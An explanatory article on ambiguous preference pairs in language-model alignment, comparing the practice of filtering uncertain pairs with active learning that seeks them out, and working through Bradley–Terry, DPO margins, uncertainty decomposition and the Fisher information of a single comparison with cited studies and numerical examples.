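# Ambiguous preference pairs in AI alignment: when to discard them and when to seek them out

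## Preference pairs and the two opposite treatments of uncertain ones

A preference pair consists of a prompt to a language model and two responses to compare. The pair's label records which response was judged better. Developers train language models on large sets of labelled pairs to align them, meaning to make them behave as people want. The earlier and much larger stage of training does not achieve that, because it teaches a model to predict the next word on a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer.

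Sometimes the people judging two responses cannot agree on or tell which is better. The responses may be about equally good or good in different respects, or the judges may want different things. Many training recipes discard these uncertain pairs or give them less weight. Active learning, a family of methods for choosing which data to label, does the opposite and prioritizes them for labeling.

### From a prompt to a trained model

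OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues describe, with the classic version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this stage produced many times that number of pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model (the "policy") so that its responses scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

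A preference label records only part of the annotator's judgment. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one common interface with a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and another with eight points and no tie. Developers often reduce the answer to a single bit before training, which removes the difference between a slight preference and a strong one. The label is also only relative, so it can favor one response even when both are wrong.

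The source of the label, often called the oracle in this literature, can be a model instead of a person. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, uses labels from GPT-4. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), Yang, Cui and colleagues use a fixed scoring model in place of human experts. Such a model gives a pair of responses the same scores every time, even when people would disagree about which is better. Experiments that use one can therefore make labels on close pairs look more reliable than human labels are.

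### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from labels to scores, a reward model needs an assumption about how scores give rise to labels. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a reward r and sets the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference counts: add ten to both rewards and nothing changes. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

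Under this formula, annotators will sometimes disagree even if none of them is careless. At a reward difference of 1, about 27 labels in 100 go to the response with the lower reward. When the true difference is close to zero, the pair is a near-tie and its label is close to a coin toss.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores that response 2 points lower. A pair has a high loss when the trained model assigns its label a low probability. Such a pair need not be a near-tie, since the model firmly predicts the opposite label.

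### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), divided by a sum Z over all possible responses. Z is too expensive to compute in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

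r(A) = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] + β log Z,

where π(A) is the policy's probability of producing A and π₀(A) is the reference model's. Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels when one subtracts. What remains is the implicit margin:

m = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)].

If A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one, the DPO loss is −log σ(m). This is the reward model's loss with m in place of the reward difference, and the policy also serves as the reward model.

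Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the policy 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response and half as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit margin is then 0.1 × (3.00 + 0.69) = 0.37, which corresponds to a 59% predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are the same, so the margin is 0 for every pair, even when one response is obviously better. A small implicit margin may therefore mean that two responses are close in quality, or only that training has not yet separated them.

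Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount that depends on a weight, σ(−m). The weight is 0.12 when m is 2, 0.50 when m is 0 and 0.88 when m is −2. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the model degenerate. But the weight also means that the largest updates come from pairs that the policy ranks opposite to the label. The policy has the most to learn from these pairs if the labels are right, but they also do the most damage if the labels are wrong.

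### How often annotators agree

Nobody observes true rewards, so researchers judge how reliable labels are by how often two people pick the same response. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, cite four earlier studies and put typical agreement at 60 to 75%, compared with the 50% expected if people chose at random.

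The most detailed of the four is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which hired labelers compared summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the subset they had labeled most, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain the disagreement. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), another of the four, one annotator matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time.

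*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is also on the list, but its figures are not comparable because its labelers picked the best of four texts, which made chance agreement 25%. The labelers agreed 38% of the time when judging the sentiment of story continuations and 46% when judging summaries, while the paper's authors agreed 62% and 61% of the time.

Other work falls on both sides of the range. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time, and a separate group whom OpenAI had not screened reached 77%. For *TaP*, three doctoral students judged 300 pairs of responses and agreed 77 to 80% of the time, with ties allowed. At the low end, people in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56% of the time. The noise level in human preference data depends on what people are asked to compare.

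Annotators' reliability can be estimated from how often they agree. If two annotators independently pick the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72% then implies a p of about 83%, so they pick the worse response about one time in six. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 would produce 61% agreement and a difference of 2 would produce 79%. These calculations treat all pairs as equally hard, but doubtful labels are concentrated on the close ones. These are difficult to find because projects often collect only one label per pair. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* usually did so to get through more comparisons.

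### Throwing pairs out and seeking them out

Developers respond to that one label in six by filtering: they pick a sign that a label may be wrong and remove the pairs that show it. A common sign is a small score gap, the difference between the scores that an outside judge or reward model gives the two responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice and disputes it, and reports that about half the pairs in two widely used data sets had a score gap below 1. Another sign is a high loss under a trained model, which the method Selective DPO uses.

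The first reason to filter out uncertain pairs is that DPO treats every label as correct. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) write in *PLC-DPO* that reversed, weak or ambiguous labels therefore cause harmful policy updates. Theorists often model this problem as a rate at which labels are flipped. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, uses a noise rate below one half to represent the effect of cognitive errors and social biases on the labels. This model assumes that each pair has a correct answer that the annotator may miss, so it fits errors and biases better than near-ties, where the label is arbitrary. The second reason applies even when the labels are correct. When two responses are very similar, DPO training on them can lower the probability of both, including the chosen one. Pang and colleagues and others call this likelihood displacement.

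Active learning starts from the observation that many labels are predictable. If a reward model already gives response A a 99% chance of being preferred and the annotator picks A, the label hardly changes the model, whereas either answer will change it if the prediction was 50%. Active learning uses an acquisition rule to pick the next pairs to label. The simplest such rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs whose predictions are closest to 50%. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the intuition that asking about near-ties is informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs. As early as 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* noted that existing active-learning techniques would apply, since the human labels were used only to train the reward model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists later methods, some of which choose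 pairs for training a reward model and others pairs for DPO. Yang and colleagues, for instance, send the pairs with the smallest implicit margins to the oracle.

Not every active method selects near-ties. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) names uncertainty and diversity as the two usual selection criteria. Melo and colleagues combine them, targeting epistemic uncertainty (from the model's lack of data) rather than aleatoric uncertainty (from variation in the labels themselves). *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes two rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

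### Before and after the label

Selection happens before labeling, and filtering happens afterwards. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, giving 28 possible pairs per instruction. One version of their selection rule compared the implicit margins of those pairs and sent one pair per instruction to the oracle for labeling. A selection rule can use the predicted preference, but only a filter can also check whether the label agrees with it.

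This difference in timing removes part of the conflict. If a model gives each response in a pair exactly a 50% chance of being preferred, the pair's loss is 0.69 whichever response is labeled as preferred, so it cannot be one of the model's high-loss pairs. A pipeline can therefore collect labels for pairs where the model's prediction is even, and later drop labels that contradict a confident prediction. If it instead drops pairs with small score gaps, it may discard the ones it has just had labeled.

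Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs between about $1 and more than $10, compared with less than a cent for a label from a language model, and that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs roughly $500,000. Buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Melikidze and colleagues describe the cost of preference data as a bottleneck for RLHF, especially in expert and low-resource domains. A bad selection rule spends this money on labels that teach the model little, and a bad filter discards useful labels that the buyer has already paid for.

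Discarding uncertain pairs can also leave some behaviour untaught. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can conflict, as when a user asks for something potentially harmful. They had labelers prioritize helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and they called for more study of inputs on which people disagree about what the model should do. Pairs built on such requests are likely to look uncertain by almost any measure. If a filter removes them, the policy learns to handle those requests only by generalizing from easier ones. Keeping them does not fully solve the problem, because a single label may reflect only how one contractor weighed help against harm.

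The argument for seeking uncertain pairs is that a model learns most from labels it cannot predict, while the argument for discarding them is that labels are least reliable when the two responses are hard to tell apart.

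## Finding out why a pair is uncertain

A model can fail to predict a label because it has seen too few similar pairs or because people disagree about the pair. More labels help in the first case but mostly confirm the disagreement in the second. Papers on preference data call both kinds of pair uncertain or difficult, and they measure uncertainty or difficulty in at least six ways.

| Measure | What it requires | Common causes |
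|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability near 50% | One reward model | A near-tie, or too little training on similar pairs |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Several reward models | Too little training on similar pairs, or chance differences between training runs |
| Small score gap | An outside judge or reward model | A near-tie, or a judge that cannot tell the responses apart |
| Small implicit margin | The policy and its reference model | A near-tie, or a policy that training has not yet changed on this pair |
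| Split human votes | Several labels per pair | A near-tie, careless labeling, or annotators who want different things |
| High held-out loss | The pair's label and a model trained on other pairs | A wrong label, a minority opinion, or an error by the model |

Only split votes and held-out loss require labels for the pair itself. The loss has to come from a model that wasn't trained on the pair, because a model trained on it may have memorized the label.

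The Bradley–Terry formula converts between score gaps and predicted probabilities, but the conversion only works for scorers trained with that formula. If a judge marks responses out of ten, a gap of 1 between two marks doesn't correspond to any fixed probability.

### The measures pick different pairs

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared implicit margins with score gaps on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. The implicit margins came from a 3-billion-parameter model trained by DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and the score gaps came from a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. The two measures correlated only weakly. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative score gaps, meaning the reward model scored the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. Other data sets showed the same pattern.

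The implicit margins of a model with 1 billion parameters correlated strongly with those of the larger one, which suggests that the margins were not mostly noise, even though two thousand pairs is not much training. However, both models belong to the Llama 3.2 family, so they may also share errors. Outside reward models can disagree with each other too. Deng and colleagues took pairs that one strong reward model had separated by the largest available gap, and found that another reward model with a similar benchmark score rated some of them as ambiguous. A score-gap filter may therefore remove different pairs depending on which model scores them.

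Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that earlier work took both a large score gap and a small implicit margin as signs of a useful pair. These criteria conflict when both numbers are large or both are small. In one of their examples, a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's implicit margin favored the correct answer by 5.5. Both numbers are large, so neither marks the pair as uncertain. But the pair's DPO loss would be about 5.5, compared with 0.69 when the implicit margin is zero, so a check on the loss would flag it.

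Huang and colleagues propose subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the score gap. The result is high when the reward model clearly separates two responses and the policy does not, which suggests that the policy still has something to learn. The mislabeled pair gets 0.7, below the data set's average of about 1.3.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two data sets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where they recorded only ties or slight preferences. The study also tested whether reward models gave these pairs smaller score gaps. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, gave an average gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most of them called a tie, and 1.34 when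 some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Discarding pairs with small score gaps would therefore remove many of the ties but keep many of the disputed pairs.

Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined one did not solve this. The disputes also had different causes. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, response length played a part in about 40% of the disputes, and errors in the responses played a part in 14 to 24%.

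### Splitting the entropy

To separate a lack of data from disagreement, one can keep several reward models that all fit the labels collected so far and see whether their predictions differ. Let p be one model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers response A. The entropy of that prediction, in bits, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 as the prediction approaches certainty. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, built an acquisition rule on the following relation:

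total entropy = mutual information + expected entropy.

The total entropy is h of the models' average prediction. The expected entropy is the average of h over the individual models' predictions, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The total entropy minus the expected entropy is the mutual information, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is how much one more label should reveal, on average, about which model is right.

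| Predictions of four models | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5%, 95%, 5%, 95% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 45%, 45%, 45%, 45% | 45% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 5%, 5%, 5%, 95% | 27.5% | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

When all four models predict 50%, they all rate the two labels as equally likely, so neither label would favor one model over another. When they predict 5%, 95%, 5% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction is fairly confident. Half of them must be badly wrong, and a label would help to show which half.

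Uncertainty sampling amounts to ranking pairs by total entropy. It scores the first two rows of the table equally, and it ranks the pair at 45% above the one at 27.5%, even though a label on the 45% pair would teach the models nothing. Houlsby and colleagues note that selection by total entropy can keep returning to inputs with noisy labels. Their own rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), picks the input with the highest mutual information.

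The rule aims to select the pair whose label is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this reduction directly means updating the model for every candidate pair and every possible answer. Mutual information is symmetric, so the expected reduction equals the quantity in the table, which requires only predictions. Houlsby and colleagues also adapted BALD to preferences. They assumed that each item has a hidden value, that random noise affects both values, and that the annotator picks the item whose noisy value is higher. Choosing a comparison then becomes an ordinary classification problem with a pair as the input.

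A near-tie can have high mutual information early in training, when the models may disagree sharply about it. Labels for the pair are useful until the models' predictions converge to 50%.

### Estimating the two parts

No one can list every reward model that fits the data, so many researchers approximate that set by training an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random settings or see different samples of the data. Using a full copy of a language model for each member takes a lot of compute, so the members often share one model and differ only in a small added part. An epistemic neural network gets the same kind of spread in predictions from a single network, whose prediction changes with a random number it takes as an extra input.

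Disagreement between the raw scores of reward models in an ensemble can be misleading. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so two models can give a response very different scores and still make identical predictions. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, adds a penalty that keeps each model's scores centered on zero. Measuring disagreement on the difference between the two responses' scores also avoids the problem.

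Another method in that comparison, a Bayesian linear model, computes uncertainty from the language model's internal representations of the responses. The uncertainty is large when a response differs from those in the training pairs. The version tested does not use the preference labels in this calculation, so annotator noise cannot directly inflate the estimate. However, the estimate misses anything that the representations leave out.

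*RewardUQ* tested four methods on three training sets, with language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each method gives a response a range of plausible scores. The main metric rewards correct predictions for which the two ranges do not overlap and penalizes wrong ones. The Bayesian linear model did best in most settings, but an ensemble did better on UltraFeedback. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, so a pair that is uncertain under a small model may be clear under a larger one. *RewardUQ* did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better choices of pairs to label.

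The most direct way to measure aleatoric uncertainty is to ask several people about the same pair, but a few votes give only a rough estimate. If opinion is evenly divided, four independent annotators will still be unanimous one time in eight. If 80% of people prefer response A, the four will not all agree 59% of the time.

### Why labels alone cannot fix a variance

Some reward models predict two numbers for each response, a mean reward and a variance, meant to show how much people differ about it. A standard version assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution. The probability of preferring A to B is then

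P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where r is the mean, s is the standard deviation, or spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the means are 1 apart and the square root is also 1. The result is 84%. If the means are 10 apart and the square root is 10, it is 84% again.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all means and all spreads by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. Preference labels alone therefore cannot determine the scale of the variances, however many are collected. If each pair has only one binary label, the data do not determine even that pair's preference probability unless the model can use information from similar pairs.

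Evenly divided votes are especially uninformative about why a pair is uncertain. A probability of 50% implies that the two responses have equal mean rewards, however widely those rewards are spread. Votes can split evenly between two bland responses that nobody can tell apart, or between two that people either love or hate. The Bradley–Terry model has no variance to adjust, so it can only represent disagreement by moving the two rewards closer together, which makes a disputed pair look like a near-tie.

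Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. The chances of passing these two thresholds are enough to determine the mean and spread of the response's quality. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its quality has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

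On four data sets with divided preferences, this method produced better reward models than the alternatives, and the policies trained with them also improved. However, existing data sets rarely include such ratings from people, so the extra labels came from outside reward models and language-model judges. The predicted variance may partly reflect those scorers' quirks.

Zhang and colleagues also used every annotator's label to train reward models that predict a distribution. These models were better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC here is the probability that a model assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen disputed pair than to a randomly chosen agreed pair.

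### How well the estimates separate

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used the variance within an ensemble of reward models to choose pairs from real human data, and found no significant benefit from this kind of active learning. They then made a synthetic data set whose label noise they knew exactly. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty predicted the model's errors only weakly, although larger ensembles did better. They think these weak estimates are probably why active learning failed.

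More systematic tests come from image classification. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For every method, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. Choosing images by either estimate would therefore give much the same selection.

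*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) shows that valid estimates must correlate if the true uncertainties do, so a high correlation alone does not prove that the estimates are bad. The true uncertainties plausibly correlate in ImageNet, which has fewer examples of the kinds of image that people find ambiguous. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found two unrelated methods, one suited to each kind of uncertainty, whose estimates correlated at only 0.15. Since the decomposition is mathematically exact, the problem lies in the set of models used to compute it.

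Comparisons with human disagreement also suggest that aleatoric and epistemic estimates do not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expressions, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with annotator disagreement. The epistemic estimate, which should not track disagreement, still reached 0.59. *Position* (2025), which reviews earlier work, reports that epistemic estimates predicted annotator noise about as well as aleatoric ones. A single model's uncertainty is not a safe substitute for annotator votes either. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found that it had correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 with human disagreement on two image benchmarks.

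Training a model on records of disagreement helps it estimate aleatoric uncertainty. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the model's estimate correlated with human uncertainty at 0.79 when it had learned from such records and at 0.52 when it had not. A developer who wants to recognize disputed pairs probably needs repeated labels on at least some of them.

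Even a reasonable estimate of uncertainty can be a poor basis for choosing training examples. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) trained a classifier to recognize 28 emotions in Reddit comments. The classifier's aleatoric estimates were higher for emotions on which annotators disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.49 on validation data. The paper then compared three rules for choosing comments, running each rule three times for 20 rounds of 500 comments. Selection by total entropy ended at about 46% accuracy and random selection at about 45%. Accuracy under BALD collapsed to 30%, 8% and 20% in its three runs.

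Inoshita and Ueno think BALD collapsed because the data had many rare emotions and no rule kept each batch varied, so BALD selected too many examples of those emotions. They did not test a version that forces variety, so this remains a hypothesis. The missing rule cannot be the whole explanation, since selection by entropy also lacked one and did not collapse. Preference data has no rare class to overselect, because there are only two labels and swapping the responses swaps the label. But a batch of preference pairs can still be repetitive, and BALD can overselect unusual prompts instead.

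The second danger comes from the rule itself. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that BALD ignores which inputs the model will receive in use, and so tends to favor data of limited relevance. For example, reward models may disagree strongly about a bizarre prompt that no user would send. The paper proposes measuring how much a label would improve predictions instead of how much it would reveal about the parameters. Choosing varied batches is not a complete remedy either. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that BatchBALD, the standard extension of BALD to batches, can itself fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

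The clearest evidence that reducible uncertainty can be separated from the rest comes from *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026). Lail treats a language-model judge's prediction as worth a certain number of human labels, and adds the real labels to that number. Suppose a judge predicts 50% for a preference pair and its prediction is worth five labels. The total entropy is 1 bit, of which another label could remove about 0.13. After 50 human labels that split evenly, the total is still 1 bit, but the reducible part is only about 0.01.

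Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge read a description of each die, which could be uninformative or very informative, and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The epistemic estimate correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the die's true randomness. The aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error. The test was easier than a real application because the method was given how informative each description was. Asking the judge for its confidence did not work at all, because its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it contained the most.

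The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people for the logical relation between its sentences. The method was given up to ten labels per item and chose a tenth of the items for further labeling. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total entropy, but choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. The method had rated the judge's predictions as almost equally trustworthy on every item, so its ranking mostly followed the label counts. In a pool of new preference pairs, every count is zero, so the ranking would depend entirely on estimating which of the judge's predictions are trustworthy. Lail could not find a public data set suitable for testing that.

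## Calculating what one label on a near-tie is worth

Mutual information estimates how much a label should reveal about a reward model's parameters, but computing it takes a set of models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula from statistics gives a similar answer from a single reward model. By this formula, a near-tie can be among the most informative pairs or almost worthless, depending on how much the two responses differ and what annotators do when the choice is close.

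### The information in one comparison

Suppose a reward model represents each response as a list of numerical features φ and computes the reward as a weighted sum, r = θ·φ. The last layer of a neural reward model usually works this way. Let x = φ(A) − φ(B) be the feature difference between responses A and B. The chance that an annotator prefers A is then p = σ(θ·x).

Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is

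y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

and its gradient with respect to the weights θ is (y − p)x. At the true weights this gradient averages to zero, because y equals 1 with probability p. The variance of y is p(1 − p), so the covariance of the gradient is

I = p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

This matrix is the Fisher information of one comparison. Here x xᵀ is the outer product of the feature difference with itself, so its entry in row i and column j is the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. Information from independent labels adds up. With many labels, the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so doubling the information roughly halves their variance.

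The first factor depends only on the reward difference:

| Reward difference | Chance of preferring the better response | p(1 − p) | Labels worth as much as one at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

The last column assumes the same feature difference in every row. Labels on lopsided pairs are worth little because they barely depend on the exact weights. Raising the reward difference by 0.1 moves the chance of picking A from 50% to 52.5% at a tie, but only from 98.2% to 98.4% at a difference of 4. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player's skill.

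### Why a coin toss can be informative

The most random label can be the most useful, though not for finding out which response people prefer in that particular pair. If people split 55 to 45 between two responses, it takes about 270 labels before the majority has a 95% chance of matching the true preference, compared with nine labels for a 75 to 25 split.

Labels can measure a close pair's reward difference more precisely and still leave more doubt about which response is better. With n labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). Nine labels give a standard error of 0.67 for the 55–45 pair and 0.77 for the 75–25 pair, so the estimate is slightly more precise for the close pair. But that pair's reward difference is only 0.20, compared with 1.10 for the other, and distinguishing 0.20 from zero requires far more precision.

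A reward model does not have to settle each pair separately, because all pairs share the same weights. It can learn from 270 labels on 270 different near-ties, even though hardly any of those labels settles its own pair. Someone who needs a correct verdict on each pair, for example to build a test set, has to buy repeated labels or leave the near-ties out. (The goal in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* is to predict the better response in every pair, so its rule gives extra priority to pairs whose order is still in doubt.)

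### Two kinds of near-tie

The second factor in the formula, x xᵀ, distinguishes near-ties that uncertainty sampling scores the same. For example, a reward model might have two features, accuracy and warmth, each with a true weight of 1. The total information in the table is the sum of the information matrix's diagonal, which equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of x.

| Pair | Difference in accuracy and warmth | Reward difference | p(1 − p) | Total information |
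|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical responses | 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Different responses of equal merit | 2, −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| One response clearly better | 2, 0 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.42 |

One label on the different responses of equal merit carries as much information as 400 labels on the nearly identical ones. Suppose the true weight on accuracy were 1.2 instead of 1. The chance of preferring the more accurate response would rise from 50% to 60% for the pair of different responses, but only to 50.5% for the nearly identical pair. A label on the clear pair also carries 84 times as much information as one on the nearly identical pair. A rule that picks pairs with predictions near 50% can therefore do worse than one that picks clear pairs if the pool is full of near-duplicates, which can easily happen when one policy writes both responses.

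A label on the pair of equal merit provides no information about the overall scale of the rewards, because the two responses would still be tied if both weights doubled. A label on the clear pair does, because doubling the weights would raise the probability that the better response is preferred from 88% to 98%. The information a label provides about scale is proportional to z²p(1 − p), where z is the reward difference and p is the preference probability, and it peaks at a difference of about 2.4. Although scale does not affect which response ranks higher, it affects the outcome of RLHF, which weighs reward against the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

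Shen and colleagues built a selection rule on both factors using a classical method called D-optimal design. The rule adds up the information matrices of the pairs in a batch and searches for the batch whose total has the largest determinant. Varied batches tend to have larger determinants: in the two-feature example, two labels on the pair of equally good responses give zero because both bear on the same trade-off, while one label on that pair and one on the clear pair give 0.42. Since the true probabilities are unknown, the rule uses the current reward model's predictions, and it takes the outputs of the model's last hidden layer as features.

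Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's data sets of helpful and harmless dialogue, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labeling from up to 20,000 candidates. They then tested how well the resulting reward model ranked 500 new responses per prompt, and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design and a version that also counted earlier labels did best and varied least between runs. Uncertainty sampling, which uses only p(1 − p), and a method that used only the feature differences both did worse than the rules that combined the two.

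All methods learned faster when they could also compare responses to different prompts, and uncertainty sampling gained the most. This fits the formula, since responses to different prompts are less likely to be near-duplicates, though the experiment didn't isolate that cause. Existing reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiment didn't test how well people would label the chosen pairs.

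### How noise changes the ranking

Real annotators make mistakes that the Bradley–Terry model does not describe. Let q be the actual chance that the annotator picks A, as a function of the reward difference z, and let q′ be its slope. The information in a label is then

I = [(q′)² / (q(1 − q))] x xᵀ.

Without extra noise, q is p and its slope is p(1 − p), which gives the earlier formula. If 20% of labels flip at random, q = 0.2 + 0.6p. A different kind of noise comes from an annotator who answers according to Bradley–Terry when the reward difference is above 1 but guesses when it is smaller.

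| Reward difference | Bradley–Terry only | With 20% random flips | With guessing below a difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.02 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0007 | 0.018 |

Random flips make every label less informative, especially labels on clear pairs. A label on a near-tie was worth 2.4 times as much as one on a pair with a difference of 2, and with flips it is worth 4.5 times as much. On a clear pair, a label for the worse response is the informative one, but flips produce most of these labels. At a difference of 4, they would account for about 93% of them.

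If annotators instead guess when the difference between two responses is below a threshold, their chance of picking A is 50% whatever the weights are. The slope is then zero, so labels on such pairs give no information about the weights, no matter how many are collected.

Whether near-ties are worth labeling therefore depends on how the error rate changes as the two responses get closer in quality. Careless clicking can produce as many wrong labels as honest guessing on close pairs, so a developer needs to look at which pairs are mislabeled, not just at the total error rate. Repeated labels on a sample of pairs would show whether annotators still lean toward the better response when the difference is small, and whether they also make mistakes on easy pairs.

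Errors can also be systematic, especially when a language model supplies the labels. Suppose a judge favors longer responses by an unknown amount. If length and detail differ in the same proportion in every selected pair, it is impossible to tell from the labels whether the judge rewarded length or detail, so the labels carry no information about how much people value detail. The two effects can be estimated separately if the more detailed response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half.

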